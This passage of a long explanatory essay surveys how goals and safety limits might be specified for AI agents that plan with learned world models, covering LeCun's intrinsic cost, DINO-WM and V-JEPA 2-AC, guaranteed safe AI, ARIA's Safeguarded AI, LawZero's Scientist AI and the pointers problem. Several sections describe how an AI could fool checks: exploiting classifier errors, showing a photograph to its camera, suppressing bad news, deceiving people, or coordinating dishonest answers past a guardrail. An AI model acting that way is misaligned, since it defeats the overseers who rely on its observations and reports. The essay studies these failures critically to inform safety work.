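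LeCun describes the kinder terms in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses at an implementation. People would rate each frame of the robot's video from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is experiencing joy or praising the robot. Developers would train a classifier on the ratings, freeze it and put it inside the intrinsic cost. Byrnes objects that the classifier might give excellent scores to a room of people strapped into beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for keeping the drips running. He sees two separate generalisation problems. The classifier has to judge scenes unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. An agent that searches for low-cost plans will also tend to find cases where the classifier or the critic is wrong.

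In the comments, one reader objected that the intrinsic cost would receive latent variables, not raw video. This matches LeCun's paper, where the module's input is either the state from the perception module or a state that the world model predicts. Byrnes replied that this might make the classifier's problem easier but could make the labelling much harder. The latent variables may reflect how the AI is interpreting a scene, which people can't easily judge. For example, if someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label might depend on which aspect the AI is focusing on.

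Byrnes then raised a more basic difficulty himself. The perception module and world model are trained by self-supervised learning, predicting some parts of the data from others without human labels. This training keeps changing the latent variables, but the cost that takes them as input is supposed to be immutable. Byrnes wrote that he was confused about how this was supposed to work.

The difficulty is easy to state in symbols. Let $C$ be the intrinsic cost and $\theta$ the encoder's parameters, so that an observation $o$ has the cost

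$$C(E_\theta(o))$$

The designers have fixed $C$, but further training changes $\theta$, which can change the cost of the same observation. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, switching between two models that stored the same belief in opposite orders reversed the goal in this way.

Another commenter, who later wrote an article about aligning LeCun's design, offered two replies. The first was that separate networks could translate the model's states into text that people understand. The commenter had no method for training these networks alongside the critic and wasn't sure the idea came from LeCun's paper.

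The second reply was that mutability is a matter of degree. An "immutable" module learns very slowly, because only engineers change it, between versions. Developers could also slow the world model's learning until the critic, the tools for reading the model and people's own understanding could keep up with it. Its higher levels might then be effectively fixed within a version. The commenter suggested that these levels should perhaps change little over any five-year period, on the grounds that this is the shortest realistic time in which the public could adjust to a new kind of mind.

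This would solve the problem within a version, because neither the cost function nor the variables it reads would change. Between versions, slow learning gives people time to notice changes in what the variables mean, but many small changes can still add up to a large one. As the commenter accepts, someone must then revise the cost function to match, so the module LeCun meant to be immutable would change with each release. The proposal also gives up much of what LeCun wants from a world model that learns from experience.

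### DINO-WM: planning towards an encoded image

Existing systems avoid the mismatch by freezing the encoder. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, an image model already trained on a large collection of images, as its encoder and trains only a transition model. This model predicts the vector for each patch of the next image from the last few images and actions. It is trained on recordings without rewards, so it has no particular task built in.

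At test time the user supplies an image $o_g$ of the desired outcome. The frozen encoder converts it into a target, $z_g = E(o_g)$, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted final state is as close as possible to the target in squared distance:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \lVert \hat z_N - z_g \rVert^2$$

The planner uses the cross-entropy method. It samples many action sequences, keeps those whose predicted outcomes are closest to the target, samples new sequences similar to those it kept, and repeats. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, this method worked better than gradient descent.

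They tested the system in six simulated environments, where the tasks were navigating a maze, passing through a door in a wall, moving a robotic arm, pushing a T-shaped block (Push-T), arranging a rope, and gathering loose particles into a square. For the first four, the table gives the share of 50 trials in which each system reached the goal. For the last two, it gives the Chamfer distance over 10 trials, which measures how far the final arrangement is from the desired one, so lower is better.

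| Model | Maze | Wall | Reach | Push-T | Rope | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 2.49 | 1.05 |
| IRIS | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.11 | 0.37 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.52 | 1.21 |

The three baselines are world models that learn their own encoders. The comparison puts TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage, because it normally relies on rewards to learn useful latent variables and received none here. DreamerV3 did as well as DINO-WM at navigation, so the pretrained encoder helped mainly in tasks where objects touch and move one another.

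The choice of encoder also mattered. Zhou and colleagues tried three other frozen encoders that compress the image into a single vector. All three did well in the maze, but success in Push-T fell from 0.90 to between 0.20 and 0.44. A single vector seems to lose the spatial detail needed to place the block. The planner's target can include only the information its encoder preserves, and training the world model doesn't change what a frozen encoder preserves.

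Zhou and colleagues trained a decoder that turns latent states back into images, so that people can see what the model predicts. The planner doesn't use it. When they also used the decoder's errors to train the transition model, planning got worse. This is slight evidence that making a model easier to view can make it worse for planning. A picture of a predicted state is also a weak form of readability, because a person can see that a block is in the wrong place but can't tell which of the thousands of numbers encode its position.

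### V-JEPA 2-AC: the same method on real robots

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to control real robot arms in *V-JEPA 2*. They trained a video encoder with about 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor with about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, without labels for the task or whether it succeeded. The combined system is called V-JEPA 2-AC, short for "action-conditioned".

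The encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, or about 360,000 numbers in all. It converts the goal image in the same way. The planner again uses the cross-entropy method, but the distance it minimises is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted state and the target:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \lVert \hat z_N - z_g \rVert_1$$

Assran and colleagues capped each movement at about 13 cm, because the model had seen few larger ones.

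They tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The main baseline was Octo, which has no world model and learns to imitate recorded behaviour. Both systems received goal images. The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with 10 trials per task in each.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
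| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video, was also tested in one laboratory. It never succeeded in picking up and placing either object, while planning with V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80 per cent of trials with the cup and 50 per cent with the box. The search with Cosmos was smaller, with 80 candidate plans in each round against 800, but it still took 4 minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. Searching as many plans with Cosmos would have been impractically slow.

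V-JEPA 2-AC also had a lot of human help. For the pick-and-place tasks, people supplied three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner used them as goals in that order, for 4, 10 and 4 steps. People had therefore already divided the task into stages, which LeCun's hierarchy is supposed to do. The experimenters also tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and the robot's base often isn't in view.

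The predicted cost was only roughly accurate. In one reaching task, Assran and colleagues calculated it for a range of single movements, and the movement with the lowest cost was in the correct direction but covered only about half the correct distance. The robot can recover from such errors because it replans after each movement, and it came within 4 cm of its target in all three reaching tasks.

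### Successors and changed scenes

LeCun's 2026 lecture lists two successors to DINO-WM. DINO-World (2025) has the same purpose but builds on DINOv3, a newer version of the image model. LeWorldModel (2026) drops the pretrained encoder and learns its encoder and predictor together. This creates a risk of collapse, in which the encoder makes prediction trivially easy by giving every image the same latent state. Every goal image would then be at distance zero, so any situation would count as success. LeWorldModel prevents this with a training method called SIGReg, which keeps the latent states spread out. A frozen encoder avoids the risk of collapse but can't adapt to the robot's surroundings.

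Zhou and colleagues expected the pretrained encoder to make their world model, DINO-WM, robust. They found some evidence for this when DINO-WM reached the goal in 82 per cent of trials with the wall and door in new positions. It succeeded in only 34 per cent of trials with blocks of unfamiliar shapes, but that was still about twice the best rate among the baselines they tested.

*stable-worldmodel-v1* (2026) describes software tools for testing world models and uses them to test a reproduction of DINO-WM on Push-T. The reproduction reached 94 per cent of goals taken from expert demonstrations but only 12 per cent of goals taken from a session of random actions. The colours and shapes in the scene were the same in both cases, so unfamiliar appearance can't explain the drop. The random session probably produced arrangements of the block that were less common in the training data.

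The experimenters then changed the scene but not the task. The success rate was 18 per cent with a new colour for the block or the agent, and 10 per cent with a new background colour. When they changed the fixed element they call the anchor, it was 20 per cent for a new colour and 14 per cent for a new size. The encoder and the way the system computed its goal stayed the same throughout, so a fixed goal doesn't guarantee stable behaviour.

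The results don't show which component failed. The encoder might mix colour with position, so that recoloured scenes have unfamiliar latent states. The predictor might then make bad predictions from those states, or the distance might give colour too much weight relative to position. The results also come from a very short paper about one task and one reproduction, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the size of the drop. Maes and colleagues have since expanded the tools to cover more environments and to vary lighting, shapes and physical properties. Their platform includes LeWorldModel, so it can be used to test whether learning the encoder from scratch helps.

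### What a goal image leaves out

DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC show that a planner can use a target in a frozen latent space to control a real or simulated robot, without rewards and with little or no task-specific training. A goal image is also easier to carry over to a new encoder than a fixed function of the latent variables, because developers can encode the same image again, much as *Stable Pointers to Value II* proposes retraining a classifier on the same labelled examples. However, different scenes may be close to the target in the new latent space.

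The goal is formally defined over latent variables, but V-JEPA 2-AC encodes each frame separately, so its target describes how the scene looks to the camera. A convincing photograph of the cup on the shelf, held in front of the lens, would score about as well as moving the cup. The robot doesn't do this because it has no photograph and can plan only a few short movements. A more capable agent with the same goal would have an incentive to manipulate its own observations, the problem Ring and Orseau illustrated with their delusion box.

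An image is also a poor way to express what people value. It fixes many irrelevant details, such as the position of the arm and the objects in the background, and it describes only one outcome. A single photograph can't specify that a robot should avoid breaking cups in general, or how much risk to a cup is acceptable to save time. It also can't show anything that leaves no visible trace. For example, a picture of boxes in the cold store looks the same whether the vaccine inside is cold or has been warm for a week.

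LeCun's guardrails would need to express general conditions like these over the latent state, which requires knowing what the latent variables mean. Assran and colleagues offer some evidence that the latent state contains the relevant information. They trained a small additional network, or probe, to classify videos using only the frozen encoder's output. On Something-Something v2, a set of short clips that tests understanding of motion, the probe chose the right label 77.3 per cent of the time. The probe has four layers of its own, so this result doesn't mean that any single variable stands for an action.

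## Writing safety specifications over an audited world model

LeCun's guardrails would be conditions on latent variables that nobody can yet read. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) instead propose that people first build or audit a world model in terms they understand, then specify in those terms which outcomes are acceptable. An AI may act only once a verifier has checked it against both the model and the specification. The 17 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, call any design with these three parts "guaranteed safe AI".

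They argue that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. Testers can find failures but can't show that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release.

An agent can satisfy a safety specification completely, unlike the goals in earlier sections. The cold-store planner had no point at which it could stop. If the designers instead require the stock to be cold with a probability of at least 0.95, a controller that reaches 0.95 has no reason to go further. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on such an upper limit for this reason.

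### What each part takes in and puts out

The world model takes a state and an action and returns what might happen next, in the form of a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification takes a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$ and assigns them a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the policy keeps the stock cold all week. The verifier takes the same two inputs and calculates a range that must contain this number. If the designers tolerate a failure probability of $\delta$, the system passes when

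$$V(\pi, m) \subseteq [1-\delta,\, 1]$$

The policy can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as it passes verification. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a readable model to be easier to build than a readable policy in many domains, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a method for playing it well. They accept that this is an empirical question.

A proof applies to one policy and one version of the model, so the verifier has to run again if either changes. Designers can let the model learn, but each revision needs a new proof before the agent relies on it.

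"Harm" is harder to define than "cold". Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition based on causal models, which describe how each variable would change if someone intervened on another. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the context supplies a default utility. An action causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and an alternative action would have led to a better one. If the controller ruins the vaccine by switching off the cooling to save power, it causes harm, because leaving the cooling on would have saved the vaccine. If a long power cut would have ruined the vaccine whatever the controller did, the controller caused no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be very difficult.

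A verifier could check the two-state cold store by going through every case, but larger systems have too many states. Designers can then look for a certificate, an object that is hard to find but much easier to check, as Nora Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). One kind is a function $B$ that gives every state a danger score. The score is never negative, it is at least 1 in any harmful state, and under the policy it does not rise on average:

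$$\mathbb{E}[B(s') \mid s] \le B(s)$$

The probability of ever reaching a harmful state from a starting state $s_0$ is then at most $B(s_0)$, because the average score can't exceed its starting value and every harmful outcome adds at least its own probability to that average. A starting score of 0.001 therefore limits the risk to one in a thousand.

An untrusted AI can search for certificates and proofs because a small, trusted program checks the result. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker for formal proofs would be a few hundred lines of human-written code. But the average in the inequality is calculated using the world model's probabilities, so the certificate is only as reliable as those probabilities.

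### Grades of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: natural language that a black-box AI interprets | 4: logical formulas in which neural networks connect some concepts to physical states | 7: a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context |
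| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

The top level for world models requires the specification to hold in every possible world, so it uses no world model. This can work for a property of a piece of software but not for a claim about hospital patients. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They allow designers to mix levels within a system, for example by modeling its sensors strictly and the people around it more loosely.

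The audited models at level 3 come closest to providing a goal that people can check. Engineers already write such models by hand for aircraft controllers and epidemic simulators. For domains too complex to model by hand, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write probabilistic programs, much as the game-playing systems described earlier write their simulators, and experts could then audit the programs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties.

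A level-4 specification reintroduces part of the problem it was meant to solve. If a neural network determines which physical states count as "a person", the formula that uses this classification can be clear and still refer to the wrong states.

### Two kinds of uncertainty about the model

Dalrymple and colleagues call uncertainty Bayesian when designers can assign probabilities to different versions of the model, and Knightian when nobody has a good basis for such probabilities. A world model can represent Knightian uncertainty by returning a set of distributions, known as a credal set.

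The difference can determine whether a controller passes. Suppose the stock becomes warm with probability 0.01 if the door seal is sound and 0.2 if it is damaged, and the designers will accept at most 0.05. An engineer who puts the chance of damage at 10 per cent calculates

$$0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.029$$

and approves the controller. If nobody knows how likely damage is, the verifier must assume the worst case, and the controller fails because 0.2 exceeds the limit. In general, for a set of models $\mathcal{M}$, a cautious specification of this kind requires

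$$\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} P_m(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \delta$$

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour because they doubt that any model of people could be both readable and highly accurate. The model would list everything a person might do without saying how likely each action is, and the policy would have to be safe in every case. But the list could become too long to be useful. If it includes pedestrians stepping into the road at any moment, however fast the traffic is moving, a car can be proved safe only if it stays parked. Designers can shorten the list to make driving possible, but the proof then depends on the list still including everything that matters.

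### What a proof relative to a model is worth

Let $W$ be the event that the model is wrong in a way that matters for the specification. The overall probability of harm is

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{not } W)\,P(\text{not } W) + P(\text{harm} \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Suppose a proof limits harm to one in a million when the model is right, and there is a one in a hundred chance that it is wrong. The proof provides no information about what happens in that case, so a safe bound has to assume that harm is certain:

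$$0.000001 \times 0.99 + 1 \times 0.01 \approx 0.010001$$

The bound is therefore about one in a hundred, 10,000 times weaker than the figure in the proof. Improving the proof to one in a billion would barely change the bound, whereas halving the chance of a relevant error would nearly halve it.

The actual risk may be much lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. If only one in ten relevant errors caused harm, the total risk would be about one in a thousand. But the evidence for both the one-in-ten figure and the original estimate of one in a hundred has to come from outside the proof. In practice, that means tests, past experience and expert judgement, which the proof was supposed to improve on.

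Dalrymple and colleagues give a version of this calculation themselves. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the policy provably meets the specification within the model, then it meets it in the real world for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

With an $\epsilon$ of one in ten thousand, this is 99 per cent for 100 steps, 90 per cent for 1,000 and 37 per cent for 10,000. A controller that acts once a minute takes about 10,000 steps in a week. The real risk may grow more slowly than this, because a single mistake in the model can cause errors at many steps. But $\epsilon$ has to hold in the situations that the policy brings about, and a policy chosen by a powerful search may lead to unusual ones.

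Proofs about software have already failed in practice because of errors outside the model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs may have been correct, but they assumed that the hardware would behave as designed.

### Can anyone model the open world well enough?

One objection is that the world is too complex and chaotic for any model to support a useful guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. They add that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would require the world to be fairly predictable. Every approach to safety also depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit.

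The last reply makes a convincing but limited point, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption more easily than an unstated one. The second reply is weaker because an AI planning a theft needs to predict only what affects the theft, while the verifier's model must cover every side effect that could count as harm. The AI's predictions may also depend on a model that people can't read.

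The specification might also be wrong. Jeff Williams told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that a proof can show that a program matches its specification but not that the specification reflects what people needed. Designers can replace a vague word such as "harm" with something measurable that usually goes along with it, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the two may stop going together once an AI optimises for the measurable version.

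Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrow domains, where people can say exactly what they want. Their examples include a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in certain locations, and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. The synthesiser's specification becomes harder to write if it mentions toxicity instead of listing sequences because, as they acknowledge, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be derived from the laws of physics alone.

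They also recommend monitoring the system in use. A monitor compares observations with the model's predictions and hands control to a backup system if the two don't match. The backup needs its own proof based on weaker assumptions, and it has to be able to act, since switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. In the earlier example, if the monitor caught nine out of ten relevant errors in time and the backup always worked, the bound would improve from about one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The monitor can only catch an error in time if it shows up in the observations before it causes damage. A monitor connected only to the wall thermometer would miss a box of vaccine that had spoiled on the loading dock.

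Designers can also approve an agent for a limited period and require a new check before it continues. By the formula above, a shorter period carries less risk. But the risk still builds up over repeated approvals if they rely on the same mistaken model, so each check has to include new evidence about the model as well as another run of the verifier.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched the programme, which runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. He originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI workflow that would produce systems for critical uses along with proofs of their safety. ARIA would fund mathematical tools, machine learning and trial applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced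 that nine teams would work on the applications (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

ARIA has since changed much of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for one organisation to develop the machine learning, but cancelled the competition in November 2025 and moved the money to the mathematical tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary commercial models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. He had also thought it more likely than not that none of the applicants would succeed.

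It then cancelled the planned second phase, which covered applications that control physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat, assuming that developers might not make high-risk models openly available. ARIA concluded that this assumption was false. Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, gives a further reason in her revised plan of May 2026. International agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient to attacks.

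Its tools are still closely related to the original design. Some funded researchers are developing a common mathematical language for world models, one that can mix digital and physical processes and represent both kinds of uncertainty. Others work on software for storing models and proofs, ways for people to review them, and how the public should decide which risks are acceptable. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects on the theory alone, at least seven of which had closed by September 2026. For the new applications, ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices.

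ARIA has not announced a demonstration of a safeguarded AI meeting a numerical safety limit in real use. The application it describes in most detail is in pharmaceutical supply chains. The team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes, and is now working with companies to test its tools.

The best results come from outside the programme. In HACMS, an earlier project of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports a more recent result from the Lean FRO, which develops the proof language Lean. A team there had a general-purpose AI rewrite the widely used compression library zlib, and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original.

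These results show that formal proofs can cover useful software, but software is unusually well suited to them. A programming language defines exactly what each instruction does, so most of the world model already exists. Even a correct specification can omit a lot. A program that copied every file without compressing it would also satisfy the property proved for zlib.

Ammann recognises that as AI systems do more of the proving, people will have to concentrate on checking specifications and assumptions. For models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, she suggests the aim may have to shift from proving correctness to checking consistency. Consistency checks would help scientists, but a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about how the disease spreads.

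### Scientist AI: a predictor without a goal

Bengio is also developing a design that relies less on hand-written specifications. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build what he calls Scientist AI. Its main component, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goal of its own. Separate code uses these estimates to decide whether to act or release an answer. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds anything too risky. The agent's objective is therefore not part of the model, and people can inspect the code that turns predictions into decisions.

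The Predictor's latent variables are sentences in ordinary language. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) explains, a second component called the Explainer proposes statements that might account for the data, and the Predictor gives a probability for each. It can answer a question directly or by averaging over these explanations. For an answer $a$, evidence $x$ and possible explanations $z$, the two methods should agree:

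$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(a \mid z, x)$$

Suppose the Predictor is asked whether a batch of vaccine has spoiled. It puts the probability of an overnight compressor failure at 0.1, and the probability of spoilage at 0.6 if the compressor failed and 0.01 if it didn't. These imply a spoilage probability of $0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.069$. If the Predictor's direct answer is 0.02, at least one of its estimates must be wrong, and a person can read each of them to look for the mistake. LawZero's training method penalises such inconsistencies. Ordinary language models receive no such training, and *Latent Coherence* cites earlier findings that their probabilities break even simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1.

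LawZero's researchers also have to prevent the Predictor from simply repeating what people write. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), their main theoretical paper, does this by separating the observation "author A wrote X" from "X is true", a latent statement that may or may not help explain the observation. If a technician writes in the log that the stock is cold, the Predictor treats it as a fact that the log contains this entry. The technician may have written it because the stock is cold, or may have copied yesterday's entry.

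The paper's mathematical results are about the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement should have given the data and the learner's starting assumptions. With enough computation, the Predictor's estimates converge to the posterior for statements about observable things. The result for statements about unobservable things is weaker, in that the Predictor only correctly determines whether the posterior lies inside a given interval. "The stock is cold" would often be a statement about something unobservable, as would most statements about harm to people's interests.

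LawZero also argues that, under certain conditions, training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. To cause serious harm, the Predictor would have to coordinate dishonest answers to many separate questions. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so training doesn't favour such coordination. The argument removes one source of hidden goals in theory, but it doesn't show how close a real network of limited size would come to the ideal. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under development in November 2026.

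Even when the statements are readable, the Predictor's numbers also may not match what people mean by them. A guardrail that asks the Predictor whether an action "would cause serious harm" has a specification close to level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, because a neural network interprets its natural-language wording. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says it is important for a guardrail to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, but that would make its interpretations harder for people to check.

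Scientist AI handles errors in the model differently from a proof. If the Explainer suggests that a thermometer is faulty, and the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.01 and a one in two chance of leading to harm if true, the possible fault adds 0.005 to the estimated risk. A proof based on a single model with a working thermometer would leave out this risk. But the Predictor can count only the explanations it considers, so an error that neither component represents can still make the estimate far too low.

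## The pointers problem: finding the variable that stands for what people value

A guardrail that checks whether an action "would cause serious harm" works only if something in the AI's model corresponds to what people mean by harm. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that nobody knows how to find or even define this correspondence. At the time, he considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He thought the values themselves were less of a conceptual difficulty than the "pointers" from people's concepts to the things they refer to.

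### Values as functions of latent variables

Wentworth represents a person as an ideal planner with a causal model of the world. The model's variables $X$ include such things as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The person chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_H[u(X) \mid do(a)]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_H$ is an average over the person's own beliefs, and $do(a)$ means that the person brings $a$ about. The cold-store planner calculates the same kind of average, but uses the AI's model instead of the person's.

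A person's values depend on high-level things in the person's own model, such as trees and friends. Few of the variables in $X$ are observations, since people infer trees and friends from the light and sound they receive. The variables also aren't a complete physical description, since people had values long before anyone knew about quantum fields. But the person cares about the actual state of these things, and wants a friend to be happy, not just to look happy. Wentworth finds this puzzling because the variables are defined inside a model that may be wrong, and someone can care, for example, about the happiness of ghosts.

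A variable that someone values may have no counterpart in the AI's model or in the physical world. The person may also never compute it. People can value the happiness of strangers they will never think about, because choosing an action only requires estimating what it would change, not the value of the whole world. An AI that could read the person's mind would therefore find no estimate to copy. There may also never be enough data to determine the variable's value. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago has had a happy life, and never find out.

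The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the environment or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. If designers had a function $f$ from the AI's latent state $z$ to the variables the person cares about, they could define the AI's goal as

$$U(z) = u(f(z))$$

De Blanc's translation map is a function of the same kind, but he used it to connect an agent's new model to its old one.

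Wentworth thinks such a function exists for some concepts. Trees form a pattern that occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different model could recognise the pattern. The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this reasoning to many other concepts. But "ghost" and "perpetual motion machine" probably don't correspond to anything. An AI that adopts the person's model to keep such variables will make worse predictions, and an AI that uses a better model may lack the variables that the person's values take as inputs.

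### Why pictures, plans and behaviour are not enough

Suppose an AI tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds from pictures. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a distant country and few people have heard about it. The AI doesn't know that the genocide matters, so it has no reason to include a picture of it. The person ranks that world as highly as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. In a third world, the genocide is in the news, the pictures include mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude from these rankings that people want to keep mass killings out of the news.

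More pictures would help, but nobody could look at enough to see a whole world. The ranking depends on $\mathbb{E}_H[u(X) \mid \text{pictures}]$, the person's estimate, from the pictures, of how good the world is. An AI that maximises this estimate will favour anything that makes it too high, including suppressing bad news.

The AI could instead describe actions it might take and ask the person to rank those. This would work for an ideal reasoner with an accurate model of the world. Real people can't work out all the effects of a complicated action, and they may predict the effects wrongly. The action might not fit into their model at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which would have made little sense to someone with a premodern model of the world.

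Watching what people do leaves a different gap. Define a new utility function over the person's observations $o$ and actions $a$:

$$u'(o,a) = \mathbb{E}_H[u(X) \mid o, do(a)]$$

Someone who maximised $u'$ would make the same choices as someone who maximised $u$, because averaging over the hidden variables for each observation and then over the observations gives the same total. We therefore can't tell from behaviour whether a person cares about hidden things or only about certain combinations of what they see and do. The difference matters when an AI acts on the person's behalf, since it can take actions that $u'$ doesn't cover. Behaviour also gives no evidence of how much people value things they can't affect, such as the happiness of someone they will never influence.

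Language models make part of the problem look easier. One that controls a robot can usually pick out an everyday object, such as butter, when asked to pass it, which is good evidence that something in the model corresponds to that object. Designers who want to write a goal over the model's variables still have to find out which function of those variables corresponds to butter, and they can't learn this from the robot's success. That success also doesn't show that the model has a variable for a person's welfare that is separate from what people say about it.

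### Tracking the truth, and what to do without ghosts

In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes five problems that people tend to discuss as one:

- People lack the mental capacity to evaluate their own values fully.
- Designers need a compact way to tell an AI to learn human values, because nobody can write them all down.
- The same behaviour is consistent with many different values.
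- The AI and the person may have different ontologies.
- An AI that is supposed to satisfy people's values may change those values to make them easier to satisfy.

Demski thinks that Wentworth is mainly describing the mismatch between ontologies, along with some of the difficulty people have in evaluating their values.

His own example is depression. People talk about it as a single hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. An AI might model all these phenomena and their links in detail but have no variable for depression. If people ask it to reduce depression, it shouldn't just convince them that they are cured. It also shouldn't use their simpler model, because it would then treat the condition less effectively.

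One approach is to look for the most faithful translation between the two models. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and he would want the AI to fail gracefully in that case instead of using the least bad one. He suggests that the AI should use models that, according to people's own beliefs, track the things they care about. Let $L$ be the true level of depression as a person understands it, and $\hat L_{AI}$ the AI's estimate. The person should then believe that

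$$\text{corr}_H(\hat L_{AI}, L) \text{ is high}$$

and that it will stay high in new circumstances. The comparison is with $L$, not with the person's own estimate of $L$. If designers rewarded the AI for agreeing with the person's estimate, it could succeed by deceiving the person.

People may reasonably believe that the AI's estimate is better than their own. Demski compares this to trusting a psychiatrist who also has a philosophy degree, a doctorate in research psychology, and a recent Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. An advantage of his condition is that nobody needs to match the two models variable by variable. But it relies on people's judgement of the AI, so someone who trusts an unreliable AI will accept an unreliable pointer. Demski acknowledges that the standard is subjective. If the hidden variable doesn't objectively exist, people have to decide what would count as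 a more accurate model of it.

Ghosts are a harder case because other values can depend on a belief in them. If there are no ghosts, nobody has to worry about whether they are happy, but Demski imagines people who explain most of their morality, including honesty, hard work and not murdering relatives, by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. He describes three ways someone might react to learning that ghosts don't exist. They might drop the explanation but keep the values, and still think lying is wrong. They might give up everything they had justified by ghosts, and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which of these values they would have had anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted.

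An AI might be able to predict which reaction the person would have, but the person might not trust that reaction and might want time or help to think about it. Each reaction leads to a different utility function, so designers could understand the AI's world model perfectly and still not know which function to use.

*The Pointer Resolution Problem* discusses a similar case, in which an 18th-century altruist asks whether animals have souls. If the altruist is willing to listen, one could explain that souls aren't really what the altruist cares about, and talk about welfare and moral status instead. One could also answer "yes" or "no", depending on what the altruist seems to be asking. This is quicker, but whoever answers has to decide for the altruist what the question is about.

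### What freezing contributes

Freezing the model lets researchers spend months looking for a suitable function $f$ and check one another's work, without an update forcing them to start again.

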